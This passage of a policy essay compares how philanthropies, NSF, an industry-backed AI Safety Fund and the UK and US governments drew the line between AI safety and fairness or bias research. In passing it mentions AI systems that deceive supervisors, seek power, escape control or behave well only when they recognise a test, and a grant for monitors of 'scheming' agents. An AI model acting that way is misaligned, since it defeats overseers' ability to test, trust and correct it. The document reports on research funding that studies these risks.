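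It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* describes it as money the coalition "will invest". But the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, said the foundations were "already investing" it, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes the money as invested. At least some of the total seems to have been existing grants under new headings.

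Six of the ten foundations joined four others in 2025 to form Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation listed the initiative's categories as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and economy, and security. Part of the money goes into a pooled fund, and the founding members spend the rest themselves on "aligned" grants.

The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). It awarded $8 million of the $18 million in the title and set aside the other $10 million for a later call. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on labour, climate and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with community researchers. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project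 that begins with public meetings in libraries, according to the Ford Foundation's version of the announcement.

The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants of its own, including $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, appear in both sets of grants.

| Programme | Its own categories | Pledged or planned | Awards announced |
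|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund (2017) | Media, criminal justice, autonomous vehicles (first grants) | $27 million | $7.6 million in the first round |
| NSF and Amazon (2019) | Fairness in AI | Up to $20 million over three years | 34 grants, with up to $9.5 million in the 2022 round |
| Ten foundations (2023) | Democracy and rights, public-interest innovation, workers, accountability, international rules | More than $200 million, at least partly invested already | No separate total |
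| Humanity AI (2025) | Democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and economy, security | $500 million over five years | $8 million from the pooled fund and $10 million from MacArthur |

### Comparing the money

Two sets of grants from 2022 are fairly comparable. NSF announced up to $9.5 million from itself and Amazon for 13 fairness projects, and Open Philanthropy gave about $16.6 million to 24 recipients for alignment research. Both sets went largely to academics who had answered a public call. The average was about $730,000 for a fairness project and $690,000 for an alignment project, although the fairness money may have had to cover more time, since NSF's first call allowed three years and Open Philanthropy's allowed two. The individual fairness awards look smaller on NSF's website because they leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence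 in Collaboration with Amazon* explains.

So in 2022 a computer scientist could get a grant of about the same size for either subject. This comparison covers only one call on each side, and omits Open Philanthropy's other grants and what universities, companies and other government programmes spent on fairness.

Later figures are harder to compare. Coefficient Giving awarded $157 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, mostly for research and the organisations that do it. Humanity AI's plan averages $100 million a year, but that also has to cover journalism, schools and the arts. Adding the 2023 and 2025 announcements together could count some grants twice, because six foundations took part in both.

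Humanity AI's money is also less available to researchers than its size suggests. On 10 September 2026, it opened a $10 million call for community projects, with a deadline of 21 October. The *Open Call for Proposals* (Humanity AI, 2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects in education, labour, or the arts and humanities. It excludes work that is primarily research and does not advance "community leadership and action". A teachers' union could apply to audit essay-marking software, since the call mentions audits and invites projects led by educators, but a university statistician who proposed the same audit would probably be ineligible. She would have no more success with Coefficient, though for a different reason.

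### Where catastrophic risk fell outside

None of the four programmes has a category for catastrophic risk. Humanity AI comes closest with "security", but the examples it gives are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. The MacArthur Foundation mentions people's worries about national security in its announcement of Humanity AI, and its $2 million grant to AI Now is for work on national security and AI. A reviewer might therefore be sympathetic to a proposal to study whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, though nothing in the category's description suggests that subject. In 2023 a senior vice president of Omidyar Network spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", but the network's five priorities did not mention extreme harms.

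Unprompted deception by AI agents, the subject Open Philanthropy favoured most in 2025, would have fared about as badly with these funders as the bias audit did with Open Philanthropy. NSF would almost certainly have rejected it because it was not driven by fairness. Humanity AI's call excludes it because it is research, unless a union or a school has taken it up. The foundations had chosen other priorities, as Open Philanthropy had. They did not claim that such work was unimportant or outside AI safety, a term they seldom used in their announcements.

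The foundations share some vocabulary with Open Philanthropy. Their 2023 list includes "interpretability", which Open Philanthropy uses for research on the insides of neural networks, but the foundations used the heading to describe holding companies accountable for bias and challenging monopolies. A search of grant databases for "interpretability" could therefore return grants for anti-monopoly campaigns.

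### Research that serves both aims

The projects overlap more than the categories do. Several of the 2022 awards described on Amazon Science, Amazon's research website, address problems on the existential-risk funders' lists.

Robustness is the clearest case. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois received $500,000 to make speech recognition work equally well for people with regional accents, second-language accents and severe disabilities. Amodei and colleagues had instead wanted a recogniser to detect when an accent was likely to make it wrong, but a better method for either purpose would probably help with the other. Feng Chen of the University of Texas at Dallas received $392,993 for fair decisions on data that change over time, such as loan applications during the pandemic, when stable incomes suddenly became unstable. Both projects deal with distributional shift, one of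 the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The fairness programme also funded interpretability. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University received $625,000 for a system that helps doctors treat critically ill patients at risk of seizures. She planned to use short decision trees, which a doctor can read from top to bottom. Trent Buskirk of Bowling Green State University planned to generate explanations of the risk scores that juvenile courts use and test whether young people and court staff understood them. Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to understand large neural networks, which nobody can read that way, so Rudin's decision trees would not directly help it detect a deceptive chatbot. Buskirk's question applies more readily to other systems, because an explanation that misleads its readers is no use for overseeing any of them.

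The two kinds of funder supported work on different kinds of falsehood. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut received $392,994 to detect the false or biased online health information that most harms minority groups. Her project is close to content moderation, since it covers social media posts and involves fact-checkers. Open Philanthropy's truthful AI direction concerned false statements by models. The difficult part of both is reliably establishing whether a claim is true.

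Marine Carpuat of the University of Maryland received $392,993 for a machine translation project closely related to alignment. The project aims to help people recognise errors in translations, for example at a doctor's appointment. These users cannot check the output because they don't know one of the two languages. Open Philanthropy's human feedback direction is motivated by the same problem. An alignment researcher could study it through a small-scale experiment with patients who rely on translation, and they would benefit directly if it worked.

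Companies now use human feedback for both fairness and alignment in the same training process. Raters may reject a model's answer because it contains a slur, is false, or would help a poisoner. Fairness researchers ask whose preferences the developer collected, while alignment researchers ask whether the model has learned to be helpful or only to look helpful to the raters. The same data are often useful for answering both questions.

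### Grants across the line

Existential-risk funders have occasionally paid for work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards to Heather Roff and Michael Wellman concerned weapons and trading systems that people were already building or using. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab is closer to fairness research, but it made up only about 0.5 per cent of the fund's recommendations that year.

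Coefficient Giving's call on global health and AI offers far more money, with grants of up to $10 million each, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). But Coefficient asked for projects to improve health and incomes in a world that transformative AI may reshape. To apply, a clinic whose current software misdiagnoses its poorer patients would have to explain how that problem relates to transformative AI.

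## Which other research funders adopted the boundary?

Government agencies, AI companies and newer philanthropies have also paid for AI safety research, and some of their definitions resemble those of the existential-risk funders. This may be because an agency copied a funder's wording, accepted its money or consulted the same advisers. The agency may also have encountered the same engineering problem and described it in similar words without having read the funder's call for proposals.

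### The 2015 letter

The earliest likely case of copying involves NSF. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director there, contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Russell had co-written the institute's research priorities, and Open Philanthropy reported in its 2017 review that he had argued for including some language similar to the institute's 2015 call in an NSF call for proposals.

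NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) came out on 28 August, four days before the institute's first projects were due to start. It invited research on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" systems, which would recognise their limits, predict when they were about to fail and act accordingly. A medical program of this kind might decline to read an X-ray from an unfamiliar type of scanner.

The two texts are similar, but not strikingly so. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and NSF wanted them to "behave as intended". The institute asked how people could control a system once it was running, and NSF asked how to ensure a system's behaviour after deployment. NSF also mentioned systems that modify themselves, which Russell and his co-authors had listed among their long-term problems. Engineers often talk this way, so the main reason to suspect borrowing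 is Open Philanthropy's account of Russell's part.

NSF left out the institute's interest in AI that greatly exceeds current abilities, along with its questions about law, employment and weapons. It also provided no extra money. Proposals had to compete with others in an existing programme, Robust Intelligence, and NSF could return them unread if they lacked a clear component of that programme's ordinary research. The letter drew attention to topics that were already eligible. Even so, NSF was now asking for some of the same work as the institute, which weakened the institute's assumption that candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for NSF's.

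Open Philanthropy suggested a second possible effect, on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) gives the programme a different history. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print out their steps. The neural networks that replaced them were more effective but much harder to follow. DARPA gives two examples of people who already have this problem, however powerful AI later becomes. An intelligence analyst needs to know why an algorithm has flagged something for investigation, and a test operator must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions.

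DARPA probably became interested in explanation independently. It wanted users to "appropriately trust" their systems, and cited research on explanation going back to 1975. It also cited rule lists that Cynthia Rudin had helped develop as a promising approach. NSF and Amazon later funded Rudin under their fairness programme. The same kind of research can appeal to a defence agency, a fairness programme and a funder worried about extinction, so a shared interest in explanation is weak evidence that one of them influenced another.

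### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2017 Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over agencies' calls for proposals than it had thought. In 2023 it helped fund a programme with its own call, recommending a $5 million grant to NSF and placing the grant in its focus area on potential risks from advanced AI. According to the call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme would invest $20 million over two years, so the grant was equal to a quarter of the total. Good Ventures was also a partner.

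A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car that has learned to recognise pedestrians. NSF wrote that, to be safe, such a system must be robust to extreme events and monitored for anomalous and unsafe behaviour, as well as accurate and efficient. NSF included obvious failures, such as wrong predictions and crashes, and two "silent" ones, in which a system reports too much confidence in unfamiliar conditions or ends up "competently achieving unintended objectives".

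That last phrase most clearly reflects Open Philanthropy's own concern. It closely resembles the "competent violations" condition that Open Philanthropy later set for some jailbreak research in 2025. NSF also said that safety might require new ways to inspect a model's internal logic, which resembles the interpretability direction in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. But NSF's description of the programme does not mention global catastrophe, artificial general intelligence or alignment, so an applicant who read it closely could have concluded that the partners were mainly worried about problems such as self-driving cars failing in snow.

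NSF excluded proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without attention to safety characteristics such as robustness. It also excluded work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks, much as the Future of Life Institute had separated robustness from capability in 2015. It excluded research on defending systems against adversaries too, although the institute had listed security as a topic and NSF's own 2015 letter had mentioned adversaries. NSF gave no reason, but it may have preferred to leave the subject to its other programmes. The resulting scope was close to the focus on accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

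The required format probably shaped the applications more than these exclusions did. Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF would return it without review if one was missing. For a delivery drone that learns to fly in wind, the sections might look like this:

- **Components:** a neural network steers the drone using images from its camera.
- **Rationale:** the drone must stay at least two metres from people on 99.99 per cent of flights, because a collision could kill someone.
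- **Safety Plan:** the guarantee holds in winds of up to 40 kilometres an hour, and a separate program checks the distance during flight.
- **Validation:** the team will test the guarantee in simulations and then on a small drone.

A team that feared AI systems might deceive their supervisors would have found NSF's application much harder to complete than a drone engineer would. It would have had to define deception precisely enough to measure it and describe the conditions under which its guarantee held. Its tests might also have been misleading, because a deceptive system could behave well whenever it recognised a test. The team would still have been eligible, because NSF accepted safety properties based on experiments as well as mathematical ones.

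A fairness researcher would have had less trouble than the deception team. NSF named criminal justice as one of the areas where such systems were in use. She could have required that a court program's false-positive rates for two groups differ by no more than five percentage points, even if the mix of defendants changed within a stated range. That property is precise and testable, and its environment is stated. NSF did not list fairness among its notions of safety, but it said the list was incomplete. Reviewers might have objected that unequal error rates belonged in another programme. Still, this kind of requirement suited fairness better than it suited deception, one of Open Philanthropy's main fears.

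Open Philanthropy also had less say over NSF's awards than it had over the Future of Life Institute's in 2015, when Dario Amodei sat on the institute's review panel. NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, read unsigned reviews and see the grantees' later reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

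### The first eleven projects

NSF expected to make about nine awards in the first round and made 11, worth $10.9 million in total. Judging by NSF's short summaries, seven concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. University of Virginia researchers planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic road situations that might make it fail, then improve it to prevent the same failures. A Princeton team planned a system to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to study power systems under rare or unexpected conditions.

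Two projects are about learning methods in general. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, aimed to detect data unlike a system's training data. The other, led by researchers at three universities, sought safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Many people would group the second with the robot projects, which would bring that group to eight.

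Only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI, and they are the two nearest to Open Philanthropy's interests. Harvard's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, the only title that mentions the long term, sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. The other project, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, would develop ways to check and enforce constraints on what a model generates. NSF's summary, the only one of the 11 that mentions discrimination, says this work should help prevent bias and discrimination and align AI with human values.

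The awards reflect very little of the funder's distinctive threat model. None of the summaries mentions AI systems that deceive their supervisors, seek power or escape human control, though each is only a few lines long and the projects may cover more. Several projects could also help with those problems indirectly. For example, a method that lets a system detect unfamiliar conditions would be useful in a far more capable system, if it still worked there.

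One project shows how much the two outlooks can differ even when they share a vocabulary. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise, with unpredictable ground and weather. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes how they interpreted NSF's requirement of "end-to-end" safety. Many researchers take the term to mean a guarantee for a whole machine instead of its parts, but Matni and Pappas applied it to the whole process of design and use. They would train the robot for the problems they could foresee, send it out, and record any problems they hadn't foreseen. They would then use those records in the next design, because a robot that slips on a patch of oil produces much more useful data than one that walks across a flat floor.

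Matni told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots". Learning from such failures is a sensible way to make robots safer, because their owners can repair or replace them. Open Philanthropy was most worried about failures that nobody could learn from afterwards. If a system took control away from people, they would not get to design a safer one. The method could therefore handle Open Philanthropy's "unknown unknowns" only if they first appeared in a smaller, recoverable form, and researchers disagree about whether they would.

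Most of the threat model had disappeared before any reviewer saw a proposal. NSF's call contained only a phrase or two of it, and the required format suited people who could already write down a precise safety property. Some applicants may still have proposed work on deception and been turned down, but the rejected proposals are confidential, as they were in 2015. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy minded. It described the programme as foundational research on how to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, without mentioning transformative AI, and it may have wanted more academics working on robustness whatever their motives.

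### How the grantees used the word

NSF made a second round of awards in 2024 and has since archived the programme. In February 2025 grantees met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (verification by mathematical proof) or research on software-controlled machines. The report also describes autonomous systems for control and robotics as the "catalyst" for the programme. NSF's call had been broader, covering medicine, finance and general-purpose models that others might build on. The grantees seem to have emphasised the parts of the call closest to their own work.

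The participants could not settle on one definition of safety, so they grouped the candidates under three headings. Some considered a system safe if it stayed out of forbidden states, as when a small drone never hits the ceiling. Others thought a safe system had to withstand attacks. A third group focused on the people around the system and argued that a model which gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. They agreed that the seriousness of a failure depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs care.

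Open Philanthropy's money may have drawn the workshop's participants into AI safety, but they used the term much more loosely than it did. They mentioned "avoiding catastrophic failures", but they also discussed small inconveniences that build up into a catastrophe. They suggested that safety in generative AI could mean an absence of hallucinations, which Open Philanthropy had just made ineligible in part of its 2025 technical call. One of the workshop's four working groups dealt with attacks and defences, a subject that NSF had excluded. That group counted damage to a model's fairness among an attacker's possible goals.

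### A fund backed by AI companies

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, came much closer to the catastrophic-risk boundary. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists its backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the forum as an industry body, and the philanthropic partners Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn's involvement means that the fund did not set its priorities independently of the existential-risk funders.

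The fund started with evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it might cause harm. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. This restriction would exclude purely theoretical work on superintelligence and audits of most résumé-screening software. In 2018, the Future of Life Institute had instead required relevance to a kind of AI that did not exist. Despite this difference, the companies and their partners were still interested mainly in severe harm.

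The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call, *RFP* (2024), shows how specific the topics became. Applicants could test whether a language model helps someone hide the production of a biological weapon, use biological design software or obtain dangerous viruses. They could also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, or build one whose safeguards are hard to remove. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000.

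Reviewers also scored proposals on "equity", meaning how a project would advance diversity in the research community, particularly for underserved populations. A biologist applying under this call therefore had to consider fairness when choosing collaborators, but could not propose to study unfair treatment by AI systems.

The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call on AI agents, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, was wider. It included detecting when an agent operates outside safe limits, but also authenticating synthetic media, such as AI-generated pictures and recordings. A disinformation researcher could have applied under that heading, but it is unclear whether anybody succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) names 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. None of the project titles mentions synthetic media,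 bias or employment, and most concern biological threats, cybersecurity or the oversight of AI agents.

Apollo Research won a grant to build monitors for "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. Open Philanthropy's threat model is easier to recognise in that grant's title than in all 11 of NSF's summaries. The fund's calls may help explain this, since the biosecurity call lists an earlier Apollo paper, on language models that deceive their users under pressure, as relevant literature. Applicants who read the listed work learn how the funder sees the field as well as the field's technical methods. It is equally possible that the fund cited and later supported Apollo only because few other groups had done comparable experiments.

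The companies that financed the fund had an interest in the results, as Amazon did when it funded fairness research. The fund said in its 2024 call that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not disqualify an applicant. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at the time, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the management itself after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. Applicants could freely criticise a company's model, but the calls did not cover other complaints about the company, such as how much it pays the people who label its data.

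### Systems instead of models

The British government drew a different boundary. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants were for research on the institutions and infrastructure around AI. Applications were due by 26 November 2024, according to Funds for Individuals' *Apply for Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK)*. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), uses misinformation as an example. Finding ways for people to trust legitimate content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope, but training a model to be more accurate was not.

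The British rule almost reverses Open Philanthropy's treatment of the same subject. In 2021 a researcher could apply to Open Philanthropy for funding to make a model more truthful, but there was no obvious category for a study of public trust in newspapers. Under the British rule, the newspaper study would have been an ideal application, while the work on model truthfulness was ineligible.

The British government was interested in both current and expected risks, and asked applicants to consider how AI might develop over the next two to five years. It was less interested in highly advanced abilities that might take much longer. Its examples covered enough fields that a labour economist and a biosecurity specialist could both have applied. They included ways to help workers retrain, biased transport planning, emergency services whose AI tools might reinforce prejudice, collusion between AI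 agents, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and "circuit-breaking" algorithms that could help contain a failure.

An ordinary bias audit would still have needed some adjustment to fit the British definition, because it examines a model rather than how employers use it. Suppose ten employers each have a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten rely on the same hiring program, which always gives the same answer, the chance is 50 per cent. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the applicant may be shut out of a whole industry. A study of employers' shared reliance on one program would fit the definition well, since the harm comes from their combined use of it.

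The guidance places systemic AI safety near two older traditions, sociotechnical research and safety engineering. Sociotechnical research studies technology together with the people and organisations that use it. For safety engineering, the guidance cites Roel Dobbe, who has criticised the framing in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of the guidance's language about powerful agents overlaps with that of the existential-risk funders, but its main distinction does not seem to come from them. In 2025 the government supported alignment research through a separate programme, the Alignment Project, so researchers whom the systemic grants turned away for studying models could apply there instead.

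### Comparing the definitions

Schmidt Sciences, which helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, describes its programme as scientific. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, its 2026 research agenda, says that the development of the most advanced AI "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Schmidt Sciences would consider a proposal that matched none of the agenda's listed questions, provided the work clearly advanced the scientific aim behind one of them. This gives applicants more freedom than a fixed list of topics, but leaves reviewers more to decide. For a fairness researcher, a general theory of when models treat similar people differently would be a better proposal than an audit of one bank.

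The table compares the programmes. Where a call does not make clear whether a subject qualifies, the entry is an interpretation of the call's more general rules.

| Programme | Who pays | Eligible work | Bias, misinformation and labour | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF letter (2015) | NSF | Systems that monitor and assess themselves | None named; bias might fit as a kind of error | No separate budget |
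| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Systems with precise safety properties and evidence that they hold | Bias possible if stated as such a property; the others unlikely | $20 million planned over two years |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Four AI companies and philanthropic partners | Risks of the most advanced models to public safety and security | Synthetic media named in one call; bias and labour unlikely | More than $10 million |
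| Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | UK government | Risks to the systems and infrastructure around AI | All three, if the project is about more than a model | None given in the guidance |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Schmidt Sciences | Scientific understanding of what makes AI trustworthy | Bias possible as part of a general question; the others unclear | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million, per project |

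Programmes that shared a funder did not always draw the same boundary. Open Philanthropy supplied a large part of the NSF programme's budget, but engineers could answer NSF's call for proposals without thinking about catastrophe. Tallinn was one of several backers of the AI Safety Fund, whose grants are much closer to what an existential-risk funder would choose. His contribution does not fully explain that resemblance, because the companies backing the fund had their own reasons to choose those subjects. They sell models that someone might use in an attack, and governments had begun to ask them about that risk.

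Some arguments also spread easily because they are simple. Participants in Alur's workshop said that industry gave safety less priority because it was hard to turn into revenue, so governments should pay academics to study it. Berger and Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving make much the same case for philanthropy. The NSF grantees may have heard the argument from their sponsor, but they could also have heard it from any economist. They used it to ask for research on medical devices and aircraft as well as chatbots.

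## How did governments define AI safety?

Applicants rejected under a funder's narrow definition of AI safety can try elsewhere, but a government that writes a definition into a law or a public body's remit can decide which harms companies must test for and which ones official scientists study. The first large international attempt at a definition came in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park.

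### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses present harms first. An early paragraph lists safety alongside fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and accountability as issues that need attention, and calls them all "critically important". Listing safety and fairness as different items suggests that the drafters thought of them as separate subjects. The next paragraph introduces "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some dangerous specialised ones. It mentions deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

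The countries called both AI's effects on daily life and its frontier risks urgent, but made new plans only for frontier risks. They welcomed the work that existing international bodies were doing on the effects on daily life. For frontier risks, they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding, develop tools for safety testing and support an international research network. A diplomat could quote the declaration when raising the problem of biased hiring software, but it didn't commit the countries to any new action to address that problem.

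The boundary is also less clear than a funder's. The frontier paragraph includes disinformation as something advanced systems may amplify, although Open Philanthropy's calls had no obvious category for it. The signatories included China, the United States and Saudi Arabia, and naming a topic in such a text commits a government to very little, so the research agenda is probably a better guide to what they meant by safety.

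### From safety to security in Britain

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute the same month and gave it a broader remit than the summit's agenda. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out four priorities for testing AI systems. Three would have suited an existential-risk funder: abilities that criminals or terrorists might exploit, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The other is "societal impacts", which covers biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy.

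The institute's work was limited mainly by the type of technology, because it was meant to study the most advanced AI, whatever the size of the harm. It could therefore have tested whether the newest chatbot gave women worse financial advice, but it probably could not have audited an employer's ten-year-old screening software.

The government wanted its institute to concentrate on research that academics and companies could not or did not do, much as the Future of Life Institute had wanted its grants to complement conventional funding. It also argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That argument gives a public body a reason to prioritize research on bioweapons over research on bias even if it thinks both are equally serious, since a university can study bias without a security clearance.

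On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. According to the official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the founding paper. They may accurately describe the scientists' earlier work, if little of it concerned bias, but neither man gave figures.

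Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. His department would address bias in other ways, such as through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. The government thus kept funding work on bias but moved it out of the institute, much as Coefficient Giving later covered poor patients and emerging economies in a separate call.

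The new remit only partly followed the existential-risk funders' boundary. Kyle wanted the institute to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, which is close to Open Philanthropy's main worry. But he also created a criminal misuse team to study harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which content moderators already deal with. Coefficient's automatic filter for Project Tailwind would probably reject a proposal on such images or on AI-assisted fraud, another concern Kyle named.

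The change worried people who work on present harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In 2023 the government had said its societal tests would build on the work of several organisations, including the institute.

The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. The UK government's official page, *AI Security Institute*, gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That description would cover biased advice from an advanced chatbot, so a researcher who read only the mission statement would not know that Kyle had ruled the subject out.

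### The American definitions

The United States began with a broad definition too. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The White House warned in the order's opening lines that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", and later wrote that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

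The order's reporting requirements covered much less. According to the law firm Covington (2023), companies had to test a model and report to the government only if the model posed a "serious risk" to security and related matters and met some technical conditions. A company might have had to report that its model could help someone make a weapon, but not that it recommended fewer women for interviews.

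Biden left much of the detail to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Some members of Congress wrote to NIST with doubts that the science was ready, including Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House science committee. Their letter complained of self-referential findings, too little rigorous criticism, and disagreement over scope and definitions, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

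*Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), the research institute Data & Society's advice to NIST, cited the letter in support of "rights-protecting AI safety methods". Data & Society is better known for its work on present harms, so at least some researchers who study those harms wanted to help define safety.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, his vice president, JD Vance, called for less AI regulation, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Fortune (2025) reports that Britain did not sign either, and renamed its institute days later. The timing suggests that Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but his letter gives other reasons, and the national security argument was already in the 2023 paper.

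In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the American institute's outside partners a new cooperation agreement. It dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and told the partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, also found that a directive to remove ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. This supports Wired's account of the new priority but does not confirm that NIST deleted those terms.

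In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its security tests will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could exclude not only bias but also the loss of control over systems that nobody has built, which worries many existential-risk funders and is hard to demonstrate in advance. The center will also look for "covert, malicious behavior", but the department mentions this in connection with systems made by America's adversaries, so the work may not cover deceptive AI more generally.

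People disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, called the new centre a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The department's statement supports both views. Government scientists would still test models for dangerous abilities, but they would also be industry's main government contact and help protect American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation.

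### Different reasons for leaving out bias

In July 2025 Trump gave the word "bias" another official meaning. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", the usual American term for programmes meant to help under-represented groups. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the administration also planned to revise Biden's AI safety guidelines, including by removing references to misinformation.

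Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to summarise job applications. A fairness researcher would check whether it describes equally qualified Black and white applicants in equally favourable terms. Trump's order instead requires the agency to ask whether the chatbot promotes an ideology. If the developer had adjusted the chatbot to treat the two groups more equally, an official might count that against the chatbot. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". He kept the word "fairness" while rejecting much of what fairness researchers do.

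None of this resembles Karnofsky's 2016 case for putting catastrophic risks first, though Kyle's argument comes closer. Focusing on "the most serious risks" means choosing risks by importance, and Kyle could also point out that another programme was dealing with bias. But he hoped that public confidence in AI would lead more businesses to use it and so grow the economy, which was not Karnofsky's purpose.

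The Trump administration objected to research on bias itself. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A funder who considers bias less urgent than extinction can be glad when someone else pays to study it, but an official who considers such work harmful will want to stop it. Evidence that biased software harms many people might persuade Karnofsky to rank bias higher, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the proposed remedy is itself a form of bias.

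### Lines fixed by rules

A minister can change an institute's priorities with a press release, but laws are harder to change, and lawmakers have to specify more exactly what they cover.

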